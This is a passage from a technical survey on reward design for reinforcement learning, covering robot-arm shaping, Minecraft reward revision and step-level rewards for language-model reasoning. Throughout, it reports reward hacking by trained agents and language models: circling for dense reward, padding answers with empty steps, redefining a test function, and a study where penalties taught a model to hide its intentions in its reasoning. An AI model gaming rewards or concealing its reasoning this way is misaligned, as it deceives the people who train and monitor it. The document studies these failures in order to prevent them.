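On the 61 Atari games, a run with EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring a run on the task reward alone, and a 59% chance of outscoring a run with the fading bonus. In most games, α rose over time, which resembles a fade. In some it fell, and in Carnival the score jumped late in training as the bonus gained influence, when a fixed fade would have weakened it. With a different novelty bonus, the gains were less consistent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could also balance hand-written dense terms, but they didn't test this in these experiments.

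Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, applied the idea to hand-written rewards. Their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), trains the reference policy on the dense reward alone. Each policy makes half of the attempts, and both learn from all of them. The algorithm calculates separate advantages for the task and dense rewards, multiplies the task advantage by 1 + α, and adds the two.

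With c = 0.1 in the cube task, hovering earns more than placing. If the reference policy succeeds in 40% of attempts and the main policy in 30%, α rises in proportion to the gap of 0.1 (ignoring discounting). Once 1 + α passes about 6.7, the success reward is large enough that placing earns more than hovering at closeness 0.9.

The protection depends on the reference policy. If HEPO's reference learns to hover and never succeeds, the main policy can satisfy the constraint without succeeding either. EIPO has the same weakness when its reference never finds the task reward, although the main policy's successes can help the reference learn. HEPO uses a reference trained on dense rewards because, in sparse tasks, such a policy usually does better than one trained on the task reward alone.

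The HEPO paper also argues that preserving the optimal policy is the wrong practical aim, since it doesn't guarantee better results from an actual training run. The paper reports that, across 29 simulated robot tasks, HEPO outperformed standard PPO with the benchmarks' carefully engineered rewards. It also reports that HEPO could produce expert-level performance from rewards written by non-experts.

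### A fixed penalty in place of a constraint

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) used a simpler method with a known exploit. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid could carry each of four pieces of dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. It received a reward for every square that a sensor no longer detected as dirty. After training on that reward, the agent covered two pieces and carried none to the bin.

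Osei then subtracted 2 each time the agent covered dirt, and another 2 if it ended the episode still carrying some. Covering a piece now lost the agent 2 and gained it only 1, and the retrained agent covered no pieces and delivered two. Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but the penalty was fixed, so the experiment didn't enforce a limit on violations. We can't tell how much the penalty achieved by itself, because the retrained agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, half of each training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning, and the experiment used only one layout.

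The study also derives an exact relation for this grid:

sensor gain = pieces delivered + violations

The retrained agent's figures are 3 = 2 + 1. It covered nothing, so the one violation must be a piece it was still carrying at the end, although the paper describes the policy as never abandoning dirt this way. Discounting may have weakened the incentive to deliver it. With γ = 0.95, a gain of 1 from picking up dirt outweighs a penalty of 2 on the last timestep if the pickup comes at least 14 timesteps earlier. The first agent's figures don't quite agree either. The sensor starts at 20 clean squares, so a gain of 2 should end at 22, but the paper reports 23.

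If a program stopped the agent from committing more than K violations, the relation would guarantee deliveries of at least the sensor gain minus K. Osei leaves this version for future work. An agent that did nothing and had a gain of zero would also satisfy the guarantee, so the agent would still need a reward for cleaning. The designer would also have to know every exploit in advance to count each one as a violation.

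## Checking a trained skill and revising its reward

The choice of a safe coefficient depends on assumptions about what the arm can do, and these may turn out to be wrong in training. After training, the designer can check what the policy does. The table lists five checks in order, with the fault that each can reveal. All of them except retraining can be done without another training run.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
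|---|---|---|
| Log success rate, success return and dense return separately | High success rate but low success return | The agent delays success to collect dense reward |
| Compare their trends | Dense return rises while success stays flat | The dense term rewards something other than progress |
| Watch the failures with the highest returns | Some failures return more than successes | Lingering, cycling or quitting early |
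| Retrain with the dense term halved or removed | Success rises | The coefficient is too large |
| Test with longer episodes | Dense return grows with the time limit | The agent can collect the same reward repeatedly |

### Logging the rewards separately

The total return can rise while the skill is failing. Suppose the designer sets c to 0.02, slightly above 0.015, the limit above which hovering earns more reward than placing the cube. The next table shows an invented training run. In each attempt, the arm places the cube on the 60th timestep, hovers at a closeness of 0.9 until time runs out, or never moves the cube.

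| Attempts that place the cube | Attempts that hover | Success return | Dense return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 15% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 15% | 75% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.03 | 1.16 | 1.19 |

The total return rises nearly eightfold while the success rate falls from 15% to 5%. The designer should log the rewards before normalizing them, because rescaling can hide these changes.

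The success return also depends on when the arm succeeds. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average discount on a success. This is about 0.55 in the first three rows, which corresponds to success at the 60th timestep. If an arm succeeds on every attempt but has a success return of only 0.14, it is not placing the cube until the last timestep.

When a learned classifier supplies the success reward, the logged success rate should come from a person or the simulator's record. Otherwise, the classifier's mistakes will affect both the reward and the success rate.

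### Dense return that rises without success

*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a study first posted in May 2026 and since revised, turns this check into a rule. The rule flags a reward function if the average return is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. It would flag every row of the invented run except the first. If the return and the success rate are both below 0.1, the study instead flags the dense term as possibly too weak.

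The rule detected an exploit in a grid task where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model had written a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so without discounting, 50 steps forward earned as much as a success reward of 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

The thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer divided every reward in the cube task by 10, the average return would never reach 0.5. A flag doesn't prove that the reward is at fault. An arm that has learned to carry the cube but not yet to release it also has a high dense return and a low success rate, and it may only need more training.

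### Watching the failures that earn the most

The designer can tell these cases apart by sorting the failed attempts by total return and watching recordings of the top ten or so. In the invented run, hovering has a return of 1.20 and placing has a return of 1.01, so attempts that hover would fill the top of the list. If most of the top attempts instead dropped the cube beside the shelf, that would suggest the arm needs more practice at releasing it.

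The recordings can also reveal faults outside the dense term. If the cube is resting on the shelf in a run marked as a failure, the success test has missed a real success. An agent may also stop short because it can't finish the task, which may be why Lee and colleagues found the humanoid crouched against its box.

The designer should watch some successes as well. If the arm learns to pass the success test without doing the task, the log records those attempts as successes, so they don't appear in the list of failures.

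### Retraining with less of the dense term

Halving c from 0.02 to 0.01 makes placing the cube more rewarding than hovering. If the arm then learns to place the cube in a new run, the old coefficient was probably too large. If the arm still hovers, the designer should check whether the training code normalizes advantages, because normalization can cancel the change in c when every attempt in a group fails.

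Training a new policy without the dense term (c = 0) tests whether the arm needed the term to learn, while continuing to train the existing policy with c = 0 tests whether it still needs it. If the new policy fails but the existing one keeps succeeding, the arm needed the dense term only at the start.

The designer should train each version with several random seeds. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, success rates under the same procedure often had standard deviations of 30 to 45 percentage points, partly because each seed used a different reward function. With that much variation, the designer could learn little from one run at each coefficient.

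### Testing with longer episodes

A longer test can show whether the agent is collecting the same reward repeatedly. Suppose the designer doubles the time limit from 200 timesteps to 400 without further training. At c = 0.02 and without discounting, an arm that hovers earns 3.12 from the dense term in 200 timesteps and 6.72 in 400. An arm that places the cube on the 60th timestep earns 0.6 from the dense term in both tests.

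The designer should compare undiscounted totals here, because with γ = 0.99 the dense return from hovering rises only from 1.20 to 1.41, an increase that is easy to overlook.

The longer limit also distinguishes slow arms from arms that have learned to delay. A slow arm succeeds more often when it has more time, whereas an arm that waits for the end of the episode succeeds near the 400th timestep instead of the 200th. This comparison is less reliable if the policy's inputs include the time remaining, because the arm never trained with more than 200 timesteps left and may behave oddly for that reason alone.

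### Auto MC-Reward: a reward revised three times

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward code for skills in the computer game Minecraft and revise it after training. As the designer, GPT-4 wrote the code; as the critic, it reviewed the code for errors; and as the analyser, it read records of failed attempts and suggested changes. The agent began with a policy that imitated about 153 hours of play by another program.

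Where ARCHIE calculates its success reward from the dense terms, Auto MC-Reward fixes the size of both. GPT-4 writes a sparse function and a dense function, but only their signs count:

r = sign(sparse) + 0.1 × sign(dense)

The sparse part is 1 for success, −1 for a serious failure such as death, and 0 otherwise. The dense part is 0.1, 0 or −0.1. Fixing these values means GPT-4 doesn't have to choose the sizes of the rewards, and it keeps the total reward on each timestep between −1.1 and 1.1.

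The rule limits the reward on each timestep but not the total over an attempt. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collects 0.1 on every timestep indefinitely has a return of 10, compared with 1 for succeeding immediately. Collecting 0.1 for 11 timesteps is already worth more than an immediate success, and an attempt at finding a diamond could last 60,000 timesteps. Penalties can likewise encourage quitting early, since receiving −0.1 on every timestep indefinitely gives a return of −10, while dying immediately gives only −1.

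Using only the sign also discards differences in size. One reward function in the paper subtracts 1 when lava is in view and 2 when the agent looks too far up or down. The dense reward is −0.1 whether one or both of these faults occur, so an agent already looking too far up or down gets no extra penalty for having lava in view.

Li, Yang and colleagues describe three rounds of revision in the search for diamonds:

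1. The original function rewarded movement, and the agent moved back and forth to collect the reward. GPT-4 changed the function to encourage visits to new places, which removed this reward cycle.
2. The agent kept dying in lava, even though it lost reward when its health fell. GPT-4 added a penalty for keeping lava in view. The agent then looked up or down so that the lava left its view, and could no longer explore properly.
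3. GPT-4 limited the viewing angle. The agent now turned left or right to avoid the lava and continued searching.

The lava penalty failed because it depended on what the agent could see, and turning the camera was easier than moving to safety. Neither exploit required a flaw in the success test.

### What the automatic reviews missed

The analyser received the success rate and the last 32 timesteps of ten failed attempts. Breaking one block typically takes 60 timesteps, so this window could cover only about half the process. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it misses longer failures, such as circling around lava or never exploring new areas. In the example they print, the list of rewards for each attempt is empty, so GPT-4 couldn't have used it to find the failures with the highest returns.

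The critic approved code with a more basic mistake. In the same example, GPT-4 swapped the two weights, multiplying the dense sign by 1 and the sparse sign by 0.1. A single step towards the diamond would then earn ten times as much as reaching it. The code also gave the success reward only within 1 metre of the diamond, although the instructions counted 2 metres as success. The critic flagged a variable with no starting value. After GPT-4 fixed this, the critic approved the code, and it later approved a revised version with the same two mistakes.

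Another listing in the paper has the correct weights and distance, and the paper doesn't specify which version trained the agent. A simple test before training would have found both errors. The designer can give the function a few made-up situations, including a clear success, and check that each gets the expected reward.

### What the diamond results show

The table gives the results of the diamond search. In the last four rows, GPT-4 wrote the rewards, with different combinations of its three roles.

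| Training | Average distance moved | Deaths | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 102.2 | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Sparse reward | 16.8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Designer only | 75.8 | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| Designer and critic | 95.2 | 49.3% | 40.5% |
| Designer and analyser | 130.6 | 47.8% | 43.1% |
| All three | 142.8 | 45.2% | 45.2% |

Training on the sparse reward almost destroyed a policy that had succeeded 38.9% of the time. The agent's death rate was low because it often kept its head up and couldn't break the blocks around it, so it rarely moved far enough to reach lava.

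This seems to conflict with the advice to leave the reward sparse when the starting success rate is high, but training was very short for such long attempts. Its 256,000 timesteps were enough for about four attempts of the maximum length. Even if attempts averaged 5,000 timesteps, the agent would have made only about 50 and, at its starting rate, succeeded in about 20, far fewer than the hundreds of successes needed under the earlier rule of thumb.

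Training with the first dense reward also did worse than imitation alone, so a designer who had stopped there would have concluded that reinforcement learning hurt performance. Reviewing the reward code and revising it after training raised success from 35.1% to 45.2%.

The gains were much larger in two other tasks. The success rate for reaching a tree was 2.5% with imitation, 4.3% with the sparse reward and 73.4% with the full system. For reaching a cow, it was 22.4% with imitation, 12.6% with the sparse reward and 56.3% with the full system.

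No run varied the 10-to-1 scale, so these comparisons don't test it. A dense reward of 0.01 might have worked better or been too weak. The comparison with the sparse reward doesn't isolate the effect of the dense term either, because GPT-4's rewards could also include a penalty for death in the sparse part, while the sparse baseline rewarded only success.

The smaller differences are also uncertain. The paper's results table gives single percentages and doesn't show how much results varied between runs. Distinguishing 43.1% from 45.2% at 95% confidence would take over 4,000 test attempts with each policy. GPT-4 may also have written better code in one condition by chance.

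The paper's example function for approaching a cow also has the wrong optimum, because it gives 0.1 for every timestep of movement when no cow is in view. An agent could earn a return of 10 by walking around indefinitely, while reaching a cow earns at most 1.1 at the end. If the agent that reached cows in 56.3% of attempts was trained with this function, it hadn't found the optimal policy. Training was short, and a penalty kept the policy close to the one the agent had learned by imitation.

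*When LLM Reward Design Fails* did vary the scale of a different dense term, a novelty bonus. On a 5 × 5 version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 100% of the time with a coefficient of 0.01, 14.8% with 0.1 and 4.5% with 0.5. On the 8 × 8 version, success stayed below 1% with all three coefficients. The scale of a bonus can therefore determine whether training works, but adjusting it may not help if the bonus doesn't suit the task.

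### Giving a language model a diagnosis

The main experiment in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested whether a language model can repair its own reward functions when told what may be wrong with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, and an agent trained on it for 500 episodes. A program applied rules to the results, such as the one for high return with low success, then gave Claude the results, the warnings and a list of common mistakes. After up to three revisions, a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success over ten random seeds on five of the study's nine grid tasks.

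| Task | No dense term | Claude's first reward | Revised reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key and corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Cross four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In one run on the key-and-door task, Claude's first reward function gave the agent 0.01 for every timestep it held the key. Without discounting, holding the key for 25 timesteps earned as much as the bonus for opening the door. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the short trial. Claude removed this reward and made further changes, and the success rate rose to 67% and then 78% in the next two trials. The final agent reached 99%.

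The last two rows of the table support checking a reward against c = 0. Every dense reward did worse than the sparse one on those tasks, including the dense rewards people wrote.

More training alone doesn't explain the gains. Agents trained without a dense term for the full 4,500 episodes, including the trial episodes, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the key-and-door task and 12.9% on the corridor. But the diagnosis may explain only part of the improvement. When Claude received the numerical results without the warnings or the list of common mistakes, success was 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% on the corridor. With the list but not the specific warnings, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining difference from the full method could be due to chance.

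In a stricter comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the list of known mistakes and a complete description of the task's code from the start. Revising the reward then changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points across two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A method that tried two reward functions, revised the better one twice and kept the best did at least as well on average with the same number of episodes. A designer may therefore gain as much from a good list of mistakes, or from trying several reward functions, as from an automatic diagnosis.

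The rule that warned of reward hacking when return was high and success was low also gave false alarms. In a small test with three seeds, removing the rule raised average success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no success condition, so their success rate was always zero while returns were in the hundreds or thousands. The program therefore warned Claude of reward hacking in every round, and Claude removed useful parts of the reward.

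Replacing the rule with one based on falling or stagnant returns stopped these false warnings but didn't reliably improve performance. On the hopping task, agents that trained longer with the original reward achieved a return of 882, compared with 525 for the revision method over the same number of episodes. The study's claims cover only sparse tasks with clearly labelled state information and agents trained with PPO.

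### Searching for the right mixture

Varying the balance between rewards can also be part of the training method. *Master Skill Learning with Policy-Grounded Synergy of LLM-based Reward Shaping and Exploring* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PoRSE, which combines two dense reward terms to train simulated robots. The first rewards progress towards the goal and is written by a language model. The second is a novelty bonus that encourages the robot to explore the features of its state that the language model has selected as relevant to the task. PoRSE adjusts the weights of both terms based on training results, and starts each new policy from a blend of the best policy's parameters so far and random ones.

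The balance between the two rewards mattered on two difficult tasks, opening a door inward and a catching task called TwoCatch. Robots never succeeded with either reward alone. Of five fixed weight ratios, 1.5 to 0.5 worked best, with success rates of 97% on the door and 25% on TwoCatch. The results are presented without specifying which reward had the larger weight. Changing the sum of the weights from 2 to 1 made little difference, as expected if the ratio matters more than the overall scale.

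This experiment also shows a limit of removing one term at a time. Removing either reward would reduce success to zero, so the designer might conclude that both terms were fine as they were. Only the runs with different ratios could show whether another balance would work better.

Chang and colleagues report that PoRSE significantly outperformed other methods on 23 of 24 robot tasks. PoRSE still beat the other methods on three tasks when its features were an invalid random selection, so the language model's choice of features may explain only part of this result. In their tests of individual components, removing the blend of old and new policies caused the largest drops in performance. Because PoRSE changes more than the reward, its overall success can't be credited to the balance between the two reward terms.

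### The risk of tuning by trial and error

Revising a reward after a training run is a form of trial and error. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) cites Booth and colleagues' *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle names two dangers of this practice, overfitting and invalid task specifications.

Overfitting can happen even when none of the revisions helps. Suppose a designer tries ten rewards for the cube task that each produce a 50% success rate on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. The best of the ten will score about 65% on average by chance. To get a fair estimate, the designer should retrain the chosen reward with new random seeds and test it from starting positions that weren't used to choose it.

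A reward can also fit one training setup too closely, so the designer should repeat the run with a different algorithm or more training time.

The other danger is that the designer keeps changing the reward until one policy looks right, without checking whether the reward ranks other behaviours correctly. Checks on the reward function itself, such as the sanity checks proposed by Knox and colleagues, can reveal faults that no training run has yet exposed. For the cube task, the designer could rank several possible attempts from best to worst, calculate their returns and see whether the returns fall in the same order.

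At c = 0.01, placing the cube on the 60th timestep earns a return of 0.78 and hovering at a closeness of 0.9 earns 0.60, as the designer would want. But an arm that carries the cube at a steady pace and places it on the 200th timestep earns only 0.57, less than it would for hovering and never placing the cube. Lowering c below about 0.008 corrects the order.

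## Outcome and step rewards in training language models

Training a language model raises the same problem as training the robot arm. An episode is one answer, or one session in which the model calls tools such as a search engine before it answers. The sparse reward comes from checking the final result. The dense terms can be scores for each reasoning step, or bonuses for format, length or valid tool calls. The calculations below ignore discounting, as is usual for language models.

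A language model has more control than the arm over how long its episode lasts. It can end the episode by producing an end-of-response token or keep writing up to the token limit. If every step receives a positive reward, the model can increase its total reward by writing more steps.

### Outcome rewards and group-based training

An outcome reward is one score for a complete response. It can come from a rule-based check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running a program's unit tests. It can also come from an outcome reward model, a neural network trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

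An outcome reward model's prediction adds little when a rule can determine success. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the MATH set of maths problems. Adding the prediction to the success reward gave about the same accuracy as the success reward alone.

Many current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question and calculates their advantages as *SimpleVLA-RL* does for robot attempts. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that GRPO saves memory because, unlike PPO, it needs no second network.

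Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake, training discourages all ten equally. If a correct answer includes a mistake that the model later fixed, training encourages the mistake too. These errors average out, but only after training on many answers.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of an answer by estimating whether it is correct, given the question and the earlier steps. Training such a model requires steps labelled as right or wrong. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used dataset. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. Yang and colleagues cite a study that found these automatic labels were often worse than human ones.

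Process reward models work well for choosing among finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem. The chosen answers were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common of the 1,024 answers and 42.4% for a single answer from the same language model.

A scorer that is good at choosing among a language model's answers may still work poorly as a training reward. Choosing among answers doesn't change what the model writes, but in training the model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as robots did with learned tests of success.

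### Why summed step scores favour more steps

The simplest way to train on step scores is to add them up. With a coefficient α, the return is

(1 if the answer is correct) + α × (sum of the step scores)

Suppose step scores run from 0 to 1, and consider two correct answers to the same question. One has four steps that score 0.95 each, for a sum of 3.8. The other has ten steps that score 0.9 each, for a sum of 9.0. The longer answer's sum is more than twice as large, although the answer is no better and its steps score slightly lower.

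With α = 1, a long wrong answer can get a higher return than a short correct one. The four-step correct answer gets 4.8, while a wrong answer with six steps at 0.9 gets 5.4. The four-step answer beats a wrong answer with ten steps at 0.9 only if α is below 0.19. If the token limit allows 100 such steps, α must be below about 0.012.

When Gao and colleagues added step scores to the success reward, their model became less accurate than the one trained on success alone, and its answers grew longer and contained many more steps. Some steps were a single word or an emoji. One answer, to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 though neither included any of the work. A step near the end, "Step nothing", scored 0.13. The whole answer had a return of 146.42, which would require at least 146 steps if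 the scores were added unscaled.

A score of 0.13 is low but positive, so the step still raised the total. Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing correct solutions. They appended nonsense steps to some and repeated a middle step in others, and both changes raised the summed score far above that of the original. A length penalty didn't prevent this. Repetition can raise the total even when the scorer makes no mistake, because it rates steps for correctness rather than usefulness, and a repeated correct step is still correct.

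### Capping the scores or paying for differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two cures. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every score and treats anything above zero as zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.2 gets a reward of −0.7. No step can get a positive reward, so an extra step never raises the total.

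Clip's weakness, like that of any per-timestep penalty, is that the model can avoid the penalty by doing less. Suppose a hard question takes five steps that score 0.6 each, and the model answers correctly half the time. The steps incur a total penalty of 1.5 × α, and the expected success reward is 0.5. If α is above a third, the model gets more reward by writing no steps and giving a wrong answer.

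The second cure, Delta, rewards differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. It drops the score of the last step, since the success reward already covers the end of the answer. If each step earns its own score minus the next one's, and the last step that still counts keeps its full score, an answer with five steps earns

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₄) + p₄ = p₁

The later scores cancel in the sum, as in potential-based shaping, so the total can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes. The sum from the second step onward is p₂, and from the third step onward it is p₃. Each step therefore receives credit equal to its own score, plus the success reward if the answer is correct.

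Delta can still change which policy is optimal because p₁ depends on what the model writes, unlike the potential of a fixed starting state. However, total step rewards differ by at most α between any two policies. By the earlier bound, when α = 0.1, the policy with the highest return has a success rate at most 10 percentage points below the best available.

Gao and colleagues report that both fixes consistently stabilized training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training with a carefully designed reward improved every model they tested, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was already specialized in maths.

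### Using the lowest step score

Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to summing the step rewards. People who use a process reward model to choose among answers usually judge each answer by its lowest step score, because one wrong step can ruin a solution. Their paper, *Stop Summation*, applies the same rule in training with a method called PURE.

An example from their training runs shows how summing step scores misdirects the updates. The model had to rotate one complex number around another. Its answer had three steps of thinking about the approach, then six solution steps, some of them wrong. When each step's credit was the sum of all scores from that step on, the thinking steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. Every solution step received negative credit, including the first, whose own score was 0.90. Stopping after the thinking steps would have scored 2.71, compared with 2.54 for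 the whole answer. Models trained this way learned to think without solving the problem.

With the lowest score, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. PURE approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight:

weight of step i = e^(−pᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(−pⱼ/T) over all steps j)

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores. The training code can then add up the weighted scores as before. In the complex-number example, every step now had a negative advantage, and the fifth step, which contained the first error, had the most negative, −0.32.

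The lower the temperature T, the more closely the weighted sum follows the minimum. For three steps with scores of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, the weighted sum is −0.14 at T = 1. Adding ten steps that score 0.8 raises it to 0.44, so padding still helps. At T = 0.1, the sum is −0.60 with or without the padding.

The table compares the total step reward under each rule, with α = 1, η = 0.9 for Clip and the exact minimum for *Stop Summation*. The last column shows the total for the four-step answer with six meaningless steps added, each scoring 0.2.

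| Rule | Four steps at 0.95 | Ten steps at 0.9 | Four good steps, six meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.8 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −4.2 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on three base models, training with summed step scores collapsed at the start. Training with the lowest step score reached about the same accuracy as a rule-based outcome reward in 30% of the training steps. Their best model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also used checked answers for a tenth of its training signal and averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

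Using the minimum step reward gives the model a new incentive to write fewer steps, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Besides thinking without solving, Cheng and colleagues list two other kinds of reward hacking, in which the answer shrank to a single step or to none. To counter the single-step case, they changed how they compared each answer with the others, using a baseline for each token.

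Checking only the final answer also caused trouble, because the rule accepted some long, highly repetitive responses that ended with the right answer. These responses could make training collapse within five updates. A test that checks only the height of the cube has the same weakness.

### A bonus for correct answers only

A dense term can also reward variety, to stop a model from settling on one method too early. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVER, which gives an answer a bonus for differing from the others in its group. One version of the bonus measures how little wording the answers share, and another measures the fraction of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others.

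Variety is much easier to produce than a correct solution, so DIVER caps its variety bonus, lowers the bonus's coefficient during training and gives the bonus only to correct answers. When the researchers let wrong answers earn the bonus too, the model earned more of it by writing longer and longer responses, and its test performance dropped severely. A length penalty stopped the responses from growing but left accuracy poor.

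On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version that combined both measures averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO baseline. On three benchmarks from other fields, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2% for the baseline.

The paper's derivation doesn't support its claim that the bonus can't change the optimal policy because it has a potential-based form. The potential is the diversity of the text so far, and summing its differences over all steps leaves only the diversity of the finished answer. The guarantee requires that last potential to be zero, which would remove the bonus altogether.

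The main safeguards are the cap on the bonus and its restriction to correct answers. Suppose the bonus can add at most 0.1. A wrong answer then earns 0 and a correct one earns between 1 and 1.1, so a correct answer always earns more. The model can still give up some reliability for the bonus. An unusual method that works 92% of the time and earns the full bonus has an expected reward of 1.012, slightly more than the 1 from an ordinary method that always works but earns no bonus. At worst, the optimal policy would succeed about 9 percentage points less often than the most reliable one. Normalizing the advantages can also magnify the bonus in groups where every answer is correct.

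The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists another method with a similar condition, Posterior-GRPO, which trains models to write code and makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for rules

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, did much to make rule-based outcome rewards the standard choice. Cheng and colleagues cite the R1 paper on the risk that a model will exploit rewards from a neural network during training. They also report that the paper lists process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt.

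This choice avoids failures like Gao and colleagues' 146-point answer. A rule that compares a number with the known solution gives no reward for "Step nothing", however often the model writes it. Rules also need fewer resources than step scores, which require either people to label steps or a large amount of computation to generate continuations from each one.

Yang and colleagues also raise a safety concern. They describe a study in which light pressure on a model's written reasoning could improve performance, but strong penalties for undesirable reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions behind harmless-looking text. A designer who wants to monitor a model's reasoning therefore has a reason not to reward or penalize that reasoning.

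However, a rule-based outcome reward can reinforce bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, lists correct answers reached by incorrect logic as a common reward hack. The rule may also have a loophole. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, for example, the model could redefine the test function.

### Step rewards in long tasks

The argument for step rewards is strongest in long tasks, where success is rare and a single score covers many actions. Three studies from 2026 report gains from dense rewards, but two of them also report that the model exploited the dense reward.

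#### One competition problem with hand-written milestones

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME 2025, a US maths competition. The model had to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation, of which there are 117. Before training, it solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the outcome alone raised this to 10.2%, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%.

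A larger language model read each finished attempt and checked for five milestones. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, each counted once, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.60. A correct answer earned 1 even if it skipped milestones, because this reward replaced the partial credit instead of adding to it.

The researchers explain that they didn't give 0.15 for each milestone because a model could find that stopping after three was good enough. Suppose that continuing after the third milestone either produces the correct answer or ruins the attempt, leaving no reward. With equal rewards, the model would risk 0.45 by continuing, so continuing is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. With the rising rewards, the model would risk 0.20, so the threshold falls to 20%.

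The reward also included penalties of 0.3 for an attempt that repeated its reasoning without reaching the answer and 0.5 for one that didn't present its answer in the required form, with a minimum total of 0. An attempt that reached the first four milestones but didn't use the required form would therefore earn nothing, since 0.35 − 0.5 is negative. For a model that hasn't yet learned the format, this penalty would remove most of the help that the milestones were meant to give.

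The result depends heavily on the quality of the reward. The researchers knew the solution, wrote milestones for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem, using 128 attempts. They call the setting idealized. The result shows what an accurate dense reward can do, but a designer who wants to train on thousands of problems can't write milestones like these for each one.

Even an accurate reward didn't lead every model to the correct answer. The researchers also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer, then trained it with partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. A response receives exactly 0.6 for reaching all five milestones without the answer, and also for answering 118, which comes from forgetting to subtract one pair that was counted twice. The model may have learned to get the highest reward available without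 solving the problem.

In an easier setting, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation. The dense reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.5% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% for the sparse reward. But Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation before training, stayed at 0% with either reward. This result fits poorly with the paper's claim that a dense enough reward can teach behaviour a model almost never shows.

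The dense reward did worse than the sparse one for a model that already produced the quotation fairly often. The quotation has 68 characters, so text with one wrong character still gets a dense reward of 0.985. Correcting that character adds only 0.015 to the dense reward, compared with 1 for the sparse reward.

#### Dense rewards that only guide exploration

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, used step rewards to find good attempts but never to judge them. Reward-Swap Policy Optimization repeats a cycle:

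1. Copy the main model and train the copy on dense rewards for three updates.
2. Let the copy attempt the tasks, and store its attempts with the outcome reward in place of the dense rewards.
3. Train the main model on outcome rewards for three updates, taking seven eighths of the data from its own attempts and one eighth from the best of the stored ones.

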